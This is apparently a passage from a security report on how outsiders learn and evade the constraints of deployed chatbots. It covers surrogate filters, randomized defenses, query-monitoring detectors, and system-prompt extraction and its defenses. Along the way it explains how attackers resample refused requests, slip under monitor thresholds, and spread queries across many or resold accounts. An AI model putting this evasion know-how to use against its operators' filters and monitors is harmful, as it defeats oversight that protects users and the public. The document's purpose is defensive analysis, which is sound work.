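Attacks that work on a copy of a system will probably often fail on the original. The copied image classifiers that Jagielski and colleagues studied agreed with the original much less often on deliberately altered pictures than on ordinary ones, and attackers rely on altered inputs. A copy of a whole chatbot also imitates the filter and the model together, so an input that gets past the copy may still fail to get past one of them in the real system.

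However, imperfect transfer may not protect the target much. An attacker with ten candidate inputs, each with an independent 50% chance of working, would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because inputs from the same surrogate are likely to fail for the same reasons. But a surrogate with a modest transfer rate could still save an attacker most of the queries to the target.

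### If the constraint changes

Lowd and Meek, like Nelson and colleagues, assume that the classifier stays the same during the attack. At the end of their paper, Lowd and Meek ask whether knowing how to defeat a classifier today will help tomorrow, but they leave the question open. Their figures suggest that the answer depends on how often the operator retrains the classifier. At one message per second, the median searches in their experiment would take between two and a half hours and three days. If the operator retrained the classifier every night, it would change before the slower searches finished.

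How quickly a constraint can change depends on where it is implemented. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Quanta Magazine notes that companies can deal with a newly discovered attack by filtering out the prompts, without retraining the model. Refusals trained into the weights usually last until the next version of the model. If an operator uses an open filter, an attacker can download a copy that stays accurate until the operator replaces or retrains the filter.

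If the operator blocks one reported message, an attacker who knew only that message has to start again, but an attacker with a good surrogate can use it to look for another gap. Sethi and colleagues found that their surrogate produced a wider variety of successful inputs than a method without one, and they expect that variety to defeat simple blacklists. Knowing a constraint may therefore help an attacker more to keep evading it after repairs than to find the first gap.

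NIST describes a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails can be robust against every prompt from an attacker who adapts. NIST therefore concludes that operators should monitor and update their systems continuously. Each updated set would presumably still have gaps, so the benefit would come from finding and closing them before attackers can use them.

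### Attackers with and without knowledge

A direct test would give a chatbot's rules to some attackers, withhold them from others and keep everything else the same. No such experiment seems to have been published. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, for example, measured how often they could extract a secret, but not whether having a system prompt makes later attacks more successful.

Sethi and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also tried a method that didn't model the boundary and relied only on examples the target had already accepted. When both methods used 1,000 queries, the linear targets accepted 97.7% of this method's inputs, compared with 91.2% for the method that modeled the boundary with a surrogate. Taken at face value, this means learning the boundary made the attacks slightly less successful.

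The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the two methods had different settings. The method without a surrogate stayed close to inputs that the target was known to accept, while the other tried much more varied inputs. When Sethi and colleagues varied the first method's inputs more, its success rate fell quickly. With equally varied inputs, the surrogate might have been an advantage.

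A bigger problem is that the researchers counted every input the target accepted as a success, whether or not it would still have done anything malicious. An input that closely resembles a harmless one may itself be harmless. In the shop, this would be like counting an approved $40 refund as an evasion of the $100 limit.

Lowd and Meek's comparison with the minimal cost partly avoids this problem, because it measures how far the spammer had to depart from the ideal message. But they only calculated how a fully informed spammer would do, and their target was a linear filter from 2005, so their result doesn't show how much attackers would gain from reading a chatbot's rules. The gain would probably also vary a lot between rules. Learning a staff code would be decisive, but reading that a chatbot mustn't help with weapons would tell an attacker nothing new.

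### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

Cryptographers have long accepted the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. An army can't expect to hide a device that thousands of soldiers use, but it can change a key within hours. If the system doesn't need to be secret, its designers can also let other experts examine it, which makes it more likely that someone friendly will find the flaws first.

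For chatbots, the principle would mean that operators should assume outsiders will learn the rules and should build constraints that work anyway. The assumption is sensible because system prompts often leak and researchers can easily recognize an open filter. The shop's payment software meets this standard because a customer who knows everything about it still can't get more than $100.

A good cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works, because the attacker must still find the key among an astronomical number of possibilities. Most constraints on language models have no equivalent of a key, so someone with a complete copy of a safety filter can test messages on it privately until one gets through. An operator who refused to deploy any filter that might fail under those conditions would probably have no filter for free text at all.

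Defenders of secrecy can therefore reply that a weak obstacle is better than none, because a secret filter forces attackers to spend time and queries, and some will give up. Lowd and Meek's results support this up to a point, since secrecy forced attackers to send thousands of test messages instead of none. But the queries may be cheap. At the price Chandrasekaran and colleagues paid, 261,000 queries would cost only about $26.

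Detection may be the bigger problem for the attacker. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that tests close to the intended attack make the attacker's aim much easier to infer. An attacker who already has a copy of the filter can skip most of those tests. Keeping the filter secret therefore helps an operator more if the operator watches for suspicious queries.

The delay also lasts only until someone publishes the rule, as Kevin Liu did with Bing's instructions. The first person may spend weeks working it out, but other attackers can then read it and use it until the operator changes it. An operator who counts on secrecy may also put off fixing weaknesses that outsiders are bound to find. Lowd and Meek defend their research on these grounds, since they believe that defenders must know a classifier's vulnerabilities to fix them.

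Secrecy seems best suited to details that an operator can change easily and whose discovery would do limited damage. The shop could reasonably hide the exact pattern of claims that triggers a fraud check and change it every month. Secrecy protects much less well against misuse that could do serious harm the first time it succeeds, because the attacker may not need the same method to work again.

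## Randomized answers as a defense

An operator who can't keep a rule secret may still be able to make its effects unpredictable. Unlike the masking schemes for radars, which calculate how to change an agent's answers, randomization changes them by chance, so even someone who knows how the scheme works can't be sure of the next answer.

### Four kinds of randomness

Suppose the online shop's chatbot decides partly at random on claims between $90 and $110 and answers the rest as usual. This noise hides exactly where its $100 refund limit lies. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, credit the idea of adding noise at the boundary to Biggio and colleagues.

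The shop could instead train several classifiers and pick one at random for each claim. An attacker who has found a gap in one classifier then can't count on that one being picked.

Periodically replacing the classifier makes what outsiders have learned go out of date, though it doesn't hide the current classifier. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a version for language models, called moving target defense, which periodically changes the model's parameters or the environment it runs in.

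With keyed noise, the system computes the noise from the input and a secret key. The same claim always gets the same answer, but nobody without the key can tell which answers the noise has changed.

### Why a defender might mix rules

The main argument for randomizing comes from game theory. Suppose the shop's staff review some claims by hand, and a fraudster gets nothing from a claim they review. If they review everything above $80, the fraudster claims $80. A cutoff of $20 would limit the fraudster to $20, but staff would have to review almost every honest claim as well. The shop can get similar protection with less work if it reviews a claim of v dollars, for v above 20, with probability

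π(v) = 1 − 20/v.

Staff then review half of the $40 claims and 80% of the $100 claims. A fraudster who claims v dollars gets the money with probability 20/v, so every claim above $20 yields $20 on average. Knowing the formula therefore doesn't help the fraudster.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, study a general game of this kind, in which the defender may use any classifier and doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. They find that the game has equilibria only if both sides randomize. The defender can do this by drawing a number t between 0 and 1 for each input and flagging input v if π(v) ≥ t. In the shop, a draw of 0.6 means reviewing claims of $50 or more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) had already shown, in a simpler model, that the defender must randomize and needs only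 a small set of threshold rules. Lisý et al. (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, randomized the thresholds of a network intrusion detector, which forced attackers into less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the detector's expected loss.

In the shop example, the $20 is an average per attempt. A fraudster who can file 50 claims without being banned expects to make $1,000.

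### Choosing between two classifiers

Vorobeychik and Li first prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees its answers can efficiently learn it too, to any desired accuracy on typical inputs. This is discouraging for defenders who rely on secrecy. The defender must have chosen a learnable type of classifier, so the attacker can run the same kind of learning algorithm on the classifier's answers.

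Randomizing limits how accurate a copy can be. Suppose the defender uses one classifier with probability p and another the rest of the time, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best copy then disagrees with the defender's answers at a rate of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals Δ/2. But good classifiers rarely disagree. Two classifiers that each misclassify 4% of inputs can disagree on at most 8%, so the copy would be wrong at most 4% of the time.

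The same figure limits the protection against a targeted attack, in which someone crafts an input to evade one classifier. If the defender uses the other one, the attack still works with probability 1 − Δ. If the defender uses each classifier half the time, the overall success rate is 1 − Δ/2, or at least 96% in this example. Vorobeychik and Li point out that more accurate classifiers leave the defender worse off after a targeted attack, because accurate classifiers resemble each other, though they don't recommend using bad ones. An attacker who finds an input that evades both classifiers always succeeds, however often the defender uses each one.

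Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should usually either split evenly between the two classifiers or use only the more accurate one. An even split is best against targeted attacks, even if one classifier is much more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, the defender should typically use the better classifier alone.

They also tested randomization on emails from the company Enron, giving each of two classifiers half the features and choosing between them at random. This made copying less accurate, but the benefit shrank when the defender trained on more emails, because the two classifiers became more alike.

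Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, try to keep the classifiers different from one another. They first trained an ordinary random forest, a collection of decision trees, on spam data with 57 features. Nine of the features appeared in at least 80% of the trees, so a spammer could influence most of the forest by changing a few features. Their method makes trees less likely to use easily exploited features and uses a random subset of the trees each time. In a small example, a spammer must change two features to win a majority vote of three trees, but three features if the filter picks a particular pair of trees and requires both to approve the email. Some of that gain comes from the stricter voting rule. A fixed filter that required all three trees to approve would be at least as hard to evade, though it would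 also block more genuine email.

### A spam filter under attack

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of randomizing a spam filter. They used 2,000 emails, half of them spam, and reduced about 250,000 word counts to 20 features. The fixed filter used all 20. The randomized filter switched at random between two classifiers, each trained on a random selection of 10.

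| Filter | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Randomized | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Randomizing lowered performance by 2.2 percentage points in normal conditions and raised it by 20.7 under attack. If every mistake is equally bad, randomizing is worthwhile once about a tenth of the traffic resembles the attack data. A public chatbot with few attackers among its users would therefore do better with the fixed version, unless the attacks do much more harm than other mistakes.

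Colbaugh and colleagues call the test preliminary. They calculated the attack as the change in feature values that would cause the most errors, with a penalty for large changes, so the test did not include a spammer repeatedly trying messages on the filter. They also compared the randomized pair with a different classifier rather than with a fixed combination of the same two classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the randomness.

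### Repeated attempts

Randomness gives attackers a reason to try the same thing again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a filter correctly blocks an input with probability p on each independent try, it blocks N tries in a row with probability

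p × p × … × p = pᴺ.

If a filter blocks an input 99% of the time, independently on each try, it blocks all of 100 tries about 37% of the time, so the input gets through at least once about 63% of the time. If the filter fails a tenth as often, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance.

A deterministic version of the filter makes its random choices once and keeps them. If the randomized filter blocks each of 100 prohibited messages 99% of the time, the deterministic version would typically block 99 of them and always let the other one through. On a single try, the two filters do equally well on average. After 100 tries per message, the randomized filter has let about 63 of the messages through at least once, while the deterministic one still lets through only one.

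That one message is more valuable to attackers, though, because it works every time and they can share it. Attackers can also defeat a deterministic filter by trying many different messages. If each has an independent 1% chance of hitting a gap, sending 100 gives the same 63% chance of success. But writing 100 different messages takes much more effort than resending one.

Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomized defenses work because of their randomness. They compared three defenses for image classifiers with deterministic versions of each, against an attacker with full access to the system. One defense, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, the deterministic version resisted the attack equally well. A second defense, which adds noise and then refines the image, performed almost identically in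 both versions.

The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. The original version classified 88% of the attacked images correctly. Accuracy fell to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83% when the defense alternated between two patterns and matched the original with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes mostly from the voting and the cleaning. Their results support this well for the first two defenses. For DiffPure, varying the noise clearly mattered, although cycling through three patterns was enough.

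An outsider with only black-box access is in a weaker position than the attacker in these comparisons. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness helps against query-based attacks, the only kind available to a chatbot's ordinary users. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that the query-based attacks of the time did poorly against randomized models. In such attacks, the attacker makes small changes to an input and looks for small changes in the response, which noise can hide.

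*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) offers theoretical support for randomization, proving that for any deterministic defense, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. This is compatible with the repeated-attempt formula, because the guarantee concerns the mixture's average failure rate, whereas a persistent attacker needs only one failure. Randomization therefore makes most sense when each attempt is expensive or risky, as with a fraud check that closes the account of anyone it catches. It is less suited to a free chatbot that lets users regenerate answers.

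### Averaging and keyed noise

Someone who wants to learn the rule can remove simple noise by asking the same question repeatedly and going with the majority. Suppose the chatbot flips its answer 20% of the time. The majority of 11 independent answers is wrong only if at least six of them are flipped, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012,

where k runs from 6 to 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 11. Eleven repeats therefore cut the error rate from 20% to about 1.2%, and 21 repeats cut it to about 0.1%.

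Finding a refund limit between $1 and $1,024 took ten queries without noise. It now takes 110 to have an 89% chance of getting all ten answers right. The shop also gives one customer in five the wrong answer. It could spare most customers by adding noise only to claims near the limit, but inconsistent answers would then be a sign that the limit is close.

Averaging doesn't reveal which classifier a system will pick next, but it does show how often the system blocks a given input.

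Keyed noise defeats attackers who average many answers or simply keep asking, because the same query always gets the same answer. It also gives the operator something like a cryptographic key, which most constraints on language models lack. According to Carlini and colleagues, such a secret must be easy for the defender to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Adding the same fixed numbers to every output fails the second condition, since an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one. Noise that depends on the input can avoid this if the system computes it with a good cryptographic function, because an attacker who learns the noise on one input then learns nothing about the noise on another.

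This repair works only for exact repeats. A slightly reworded message is a new input with new noise, so a persistent outsider can still collect many independent answers to the same question. The shop could prevent this by computing the noise from the order number and the amount rather than the wording, but a filter for free text has no such short list of relevant facts.

Keyed noise also makes mistakes permanent. If it causes an honest customer's request to be refused, that request is refused every time, and if it lets a prohibited request through, anyone can reuse that request. Replacing the key corrects these mistakes but creates others, and it gives attackers a new random answer to each request they repeat.

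### Language models that refuse only sometimes

Language models already choose their words partly at random, though their developers didn't intend this as a defense. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model is supposed to choose the highest-scoring word every time.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models change whether they refuse when a request is repeated. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. The average was 24.9%, or 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals.

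Low temperatures reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of requests got different labels with different seeds. At temperature 0, the range was 5% to 12%, partly because the labeling model was inconsistent. But the replies also varied. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same reply all five times for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny differences in how graphics chips round numbers. An operator who wanted the consistency of keyed noise would first have to make the rest of the system reproducible.

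The repeated-attempt formula matters most for requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed 89% of the copyright requests as unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Across all four models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced at least one full answer in 20 tries. For the median combination among these, Larsen expects the first full answer after two tries, so the model answers about half the time. Many of these cases are therefore requests the model handles inconsistently, rather than requests it almost always refuses. The models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the requests were not disguised.

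Inconsistent refusals are a poor way to restrict access to answers. People with ordinary purposes may accept the first refusal, while someone determined to get an answer asks again, so the randomness favors the users the operator most wants to stop.

Evaluators also need more tests when answers are random. A single test of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from all 20 tries for 92.5% of requests. At temperature 1, a single test matched the majority of five tries 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three tries matched it about 95% of the time. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical deployments, which is the opposite of adding noise. Random refusals also make it harder for auditors to compare how a chatbot treats two groups. If the chatbot randomly refuses 10% of requests from each group, a sample of 100 requests per group will often show a gap of four percentage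 points by chance.

### Tests of randomized safety filters

Recent work on randomized filters for language models mostly builds on SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes. SmoothLLM defends against attacks that add a computer-optimized string of characters, called an adversarial suffix, to a prohibited request. Changing a small percentage of the suffix's characters often cuts the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten. So SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly alters characters in each, and combines the model's responses.

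Here the operator benefits from averaging. If each altered copy independently had an 80% chance of leading to the right decision, the majority of 11 copies would be right 98.8% of the time. Adding copies makes the combined decision more accurate and less random, so a persistent attacker has less randomness to exploit, but the operator has to run the model on every copy.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested three randomized defenses and four deterministic ones against a strong attacker with full access to the system. The table shows how many of 50 harmful requests still got a refusal.

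| Model | Deterministic defenses | Random word replacement | Random masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0% | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–2% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 82% | 80% | 64% |

The attacker could add 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which Chen and colleagues consider enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a filter. They therefore think that successful attacks exist and that the randomness kept their search from finding them. The figures are upper limits on the true robustness, which is probably well below them. The repeated-attempt formula doesn't apply to these figures directly, because they are shares of requests rather than the chance of blocking one request on each try.

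Chen and colleagues get a lower limit by proving how much an attacker can change a filter's average decision over all the random alterations. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the system hides each word with probability 0.8 before the filter reads the message, and the filter flags 90% of the masked versions. An attacker who replaces two words has no effect when both are hidden, which happens 0.8² = 64% of the time. The replacement can therefore lower the share of flagged versions by at most 36 points, to 54%, so a majority vote over enough versions still blocks the message. With five replaced words, the guaranteed share falls to 23%, which is too low to guarantee that a majority vote blocks the message.

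Chen and colleagues could guarantee that a filter based on GPT-4o would keep the same decision when an attacker changed up to about two tokens, on average. For a filter based on Llama 3 8B, with the attacker limited to a suffix, the average was about six. The true robustness against 20-token attacks remains unknown.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calculates the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack, assuming that the attacker doesn't know the random seeds and can't adjust the suffix while the system is processing the copies. Both assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot's users. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) provides a general analysis for comparing defenses of this type and introduces a new defense that also tries to repair the altered prompt.

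More randomness can also make a model less useful. *DiffuGuard* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a text's missing words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In one of its experiments, more randomness in that process made attacks on all four models less successful but also made the models' writing worse.

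## Other defenses: less informative answers, monitoring of queries, and disclosure

Randomizing answers makes a system less reliable for everyone who uses it. Operators can instead give accurate but less informative answers, monitor for suspicious patterns of queries, or make the system prompt harder to extract. They can also choose constraints that still work when outsiders know about them. Zhao and colleagues describe balancing access, security and usefulness as a continuing difficulty for defenses against copying. Auditors make this balance harder to achieve because they send many of the same queries as attackers.

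### Less information in each answer

An operator might start by hiding the model's scores, which reveal far more than its verdicts. OWASP, a community that publishes free advice on software security, lists this among the general controls in its guide *Input threats* because many attacks rely on detailed output. The guide notes that this does little if the attacker can work on the same model or a similar one elsewhere.

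Rounding the scores is a milder version. If a service that uses a logistic classifier returns 0.73 instead of 16 digits, an outsider can work out only that the weighted total inside the classifier is between about 0.97 and 1.02, so each answer gives a range instead of an exact equation. The range is much wider at the extremes, where a score of 1.00 means only that the total is above about 5.3. A two-digit score has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, compared with up to 53 before, though that is still several times as much as a bare verdict.

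Tramèr and colleagues found that removing the scores entirely slows copying but doesn't prevent it, and Lowd and Meek's spammers never had scores. Removing them would also take them away from developers who use them to judge how sure a model is, and from auditors, who could use them to notice that a provider has changed its model.

An operator can also make all refusals look alike to hide whether a filter or the model refused. But changing the message apparently isn't enough, since Hackett and Garraghan's method detected the filter no matter how the system presented a block.

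Uniform refusals are also hard on ordinary users. A customer who asks for $180 and reads only "Sorry, I can't help with that" doesn't know whether to ask for less, send a receipt or call someone. Many will rephrase the request and try again, which looks a lot like probing.

How much an explanation reveals depends on the rule. "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval" reveals the exact limit in one answer, while an outsider would otherwise need about ten answers to find it. This does the shop very little harm if its payment software enforces the limit. Explaining a fraud check would be a mistake, because fraudsters could adjust their claims to pass it. The shop could instead show customers a fixed notice that their claim needs a review and how to appeal, without saying what triggered it. Such a notice is also more trustworthy than a reason the model makes up on the spot.

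When a product's refusals all look the same, an auditor can still measure how often it refuses but will struggle to tell which company is responsible. The operator knows, and could publish separate totals for filter blocks and model refusals. Those totals would be of little use to attackers, because they don't show what caused any particular refusal.

### Watching the sequence of queries

A defender can rarely tell from a single query what its sender is after. But mapping a boundary usually takes many similar queries, and a defender who keeps a record of queries can look for them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) as a way to catch attackers while they are still searching for an input that works. Researchers call such a defense stateful because its response to a query depends on earlier ones.

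*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design of a stateful defense. The defense converts each query into a set of features and compares them with those of every stored query. If any similarity exceeds a threshold τ, the defense rejects the query or bans the account. Lowering τ catches more attackers but also more innocent users.

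This can work very well. The same paper reports that one defense, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading query-based attacks to as low as 0%, and that another, SEAT, forced someone copying a model to open as many as 65 accounts.

These results may not hold against attackers who know about the defense. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues introduced a new class of attacks that can get around defenses like theirs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that adaptive attackers can keep their queries just different enough to stay under the threshold, and that ordinary queries are sometimes similar by chance. *Blacklight* (2020) criticizes the original detector for clearing its history after each detection, which meant that it caught only a small share of the queries in an attack. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore carry on.

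*MalProtect* (2023) reports that a query-based attack evaded unmonitored malware detectors more than 70% of the time on average. Earlier stateful defenses still let the attack succeed more than 60% of the time in most cases, while the paper's own system held the rate to about 18% at most. The attack chose its changes at random, so a more careful attacker might do better.

### Detecting attempts to extract a prompt

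Most of this research is about images or malware. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to system prompts with a monitor called AdvGuard, which has access only to the users' messages, not to the prompt or the model's replies.

AdvGuard first scores each message by itself and can block it immediately. It then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so related messages form clusters. A statistical test picks out clusters whose similarities add up to an unusually high total. Someone revising an essay can also produce such a cluster, so a neural network examines how the links are arranged before the system blocks the rest of the session.

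When the researchers mixed extraction attempts with ordinary queries, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attempts and raised false alarms on at most 3.4% of the ordinary queries. Two existing filters, which judge each message separately, caught about 35% and 71% of the attempts in the attack that was hardest for them, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%. AdvGuard delayed each query by an average of 33 milliseconds, which a chatbot's users wouldn't notice.

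The sequence analysis helped. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, the single-message detector alone caught 69% of attempts and wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary messages. With all its stages, AdvGuard caught every attempt and wrongly flagged about 3%.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate may be too high in practice. In the mixed tests, one query in ten was an attack, but the share on a public chatbot is probably far lower. If it were one in 1,000, the false-alarm rates of 1.3% to 3.4% found in the tests with conversations would produce 13 to 34 false alarms for every real attempt. An operator could tolerate that if a false alarm only slowed the user down, but not if it ended the session.

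Many extraction attempts are also too short for this kind of analysis, which starts only once a cluster contains 30 messages. Most of the successful conversations in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues needed only one message. AdvGuard has only its single-message detector against those. That detector caught at least 95% of the attempts in a separate set of tests, compared with the earlier 69%, so its performance evidently depends a lot on the attack.

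Nayan and colleagues also leave out attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. They acknowledge that this is possible, but argue that it would make the attack more expensive and less efficient.

### Limits on accounts

Rate limits are a simpler use of the same record of who sends what. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute, which gives the operator time to notice it. According to the guide, rate limits slow attacks but don't prevent them.

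The delay depends on how many queries are needed. At one query a minute, Hackett and Garraghan could detect a filter in 40 minutes, and Rager and colleagues could send the 1,000 prompts for their list of forbidden topics in 17 hours. Lowd and Meek's longest median search, at 261,000 queries, would take about six months.

All of this assumes that the attacker uses one account. At one query per minute, a single account would need 30 years to complete the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. The 24,000 accounts that the companies allegedly used could complete them in 11 hours if the exchanges were divided evenly. OWASP therefore also recommends a cap on total use across all accounts. But a cap low enough to stop a campaign of that size could also shut out customers at busy times, so a large provider has to look for accounts that act together, as Anthropic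 evidently did.

Limits on accounts are also much less effective if people can buy access from someone else. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency was describing cyberattacks, but people studying a model's constraints can also use resold access to spread queries over accounts in other people's names, and they lose little if one account is banned.

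Auditors can't easily escape these limits, because they generally want to use a service honestly. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* relied on more than 225,000 requests, which would take five months at one per minute. It compared the same requests from different personas, and a stateful defense is designed to detect such near-duplicates. An operator could register auditors and exempt them from the limits, but it would then know which queries were part of an audit and could answer them differently. Auditors would still need some ordinary accounts to check whether it did.

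Monitoring also reduces privacy for users who aren't probing the model, because the operator has to store what they write. OWASP notes that privacy law may restrict how long the operator can keep these records.

### Making the prompt harder to extract

The easiest way to protect a system prompt is to add a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four commercial models with prompts they had written. The instruction lowered the average similarity in meaning between the extracted and true prompts from 0.719 to 0.676, a reduction of 6.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the similarity rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616.

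A much longer instruction, which described known kinds of extraction attempts and how to respond to them, lowered the average similarity to 0.587, or 18.4% below the unprotected level, and no model's similarity fell below 0.5. This modest gain may overstate the protection against new attacks, because the instruction covered the same kinds of attempts that the researchers then made. The instruction may also have protected the important details much better or much worse than the average suggests.

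Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, had more success by rewording the whole prompt. They started with up to 46 prompts containing confidential details. The models always withheld these details when asked for them directly, but often revealed them in response to indirect requests. The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt so that its confidentiality rule was explicit, covered partial disclosure and took priority over any user request.

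The table shows how often the prompts leaked before and after. The averages cover 13 kinds of indirect request, and the last two columns give the rate for the kind that worked best on each model.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Highest before | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 15% | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 13% | 87% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 3% | 63% | 13% |
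| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 41% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral Small | 48% | 5% | 76% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 53% | 14% | 83% | 57% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 29% | 5% | 59% | 29% |

The averages fell sharply for every model except Llama. But an attacker cares more about the highest rate, because one successful request is enough, and that rate stayed above 50% for three of the seven models. Rewording takes almost no effort and requires no retraining, so it seems worth doing, but it wouldn't protect a password. Sahu and colleagues measured only leaks and didn't test whether the rewritten prompts made the models less helpful.

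Other defenses do more than change the instructions. Nayan and colleagues compared several of them with AdvGuard. They ran two automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies against four open models, including GPT-2, the oldest. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eight combinations of attack and model.

| Defense | Prompts recovered exactly | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
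| None | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions around each user message | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Filter that removes prompt text from replies | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 0–4% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

Instructions were again the least effective defense, and on one of the models they made almost no difference. The output filter usually prevented exact copies, but the extracted text often kept some of the prompt's meaning, presumably because a filter that checks for the prompt's wording can miss a paraphrase.

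Prompt obfuscation replaces the prompt with an optimized version that should have the same effect on the model but reveal less of the original. PromptKeeper uses a statistical test to decide whether a reply leaks the prompt. If it does, the model writes a new reply from a dummy prompt. Both defenses did about as well as AdvGuard, but the operator has to do more, either optimizing a new prompt or controlling how the model generates text. PromptKeeper's false alarms could also be awkward, because the customer would get a reply written without the shop's real rules.

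None of these defenses hides what the rules do, so customers who compared notes would still discover that nobody gets more than $100.

Auditors mostly study behavior, which they can observe even when the prompt is protected. But they may also want to know whether a refusal reflects an operator's deliberate choice, and if the prompt can't be extracted, people outside the company have no way to check it.

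### Constraints that don't need secrecy

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It argues that people who use an application and watch its responses will almost certainly work out many of the rules, even if they never see the wording. The danger comes from putting information such as passwords in the prompt, or from relying on it for tasks such as checking who may see a customer's records.

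One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit could exceed it. By its own argument, though, they could do so only if the bank relied on the chatbot to enforce the limit. If the bank's transaction system checks the amount, knowing the limit doesn't help an attacker get around it, so the bank could publish the limit.

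OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications on August 3, 2026. The entry on prompts is now called "hidden context exposure" and also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders could discover all of this, to keep passwords out of it, and not to rely on it alone to enforce permissions or policies. In SC Media's wording, this advice is a little softer than the 2025 version, since it allows a rule in the prompt if a firmer check backs it up.

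OWASP (2026) says it tested experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents for the new edition of its list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, concludes that operators should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and should enforce limits on what it can access and do.

The shop's payment software, which satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, is a check of this kind. OWASP also recommends dividing tasks that need different levels of access among several agents, and giving each agent only the permissions it needs. Someone has to build and maintain these checks, and they make the system less flexible, because a chatbot that can't refund more than $100 can't make a sensible exception. They also work only for rules that a program can apply exactly. A program can compare a refund with a limit, but it can't reliably decide whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon, so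 operators still need trained refusals and filters for such decisions.

An exact check is convenient for auditors because it gives the same answer every time. A few queries are enough to establish the limit, and publishing it would do no harm.
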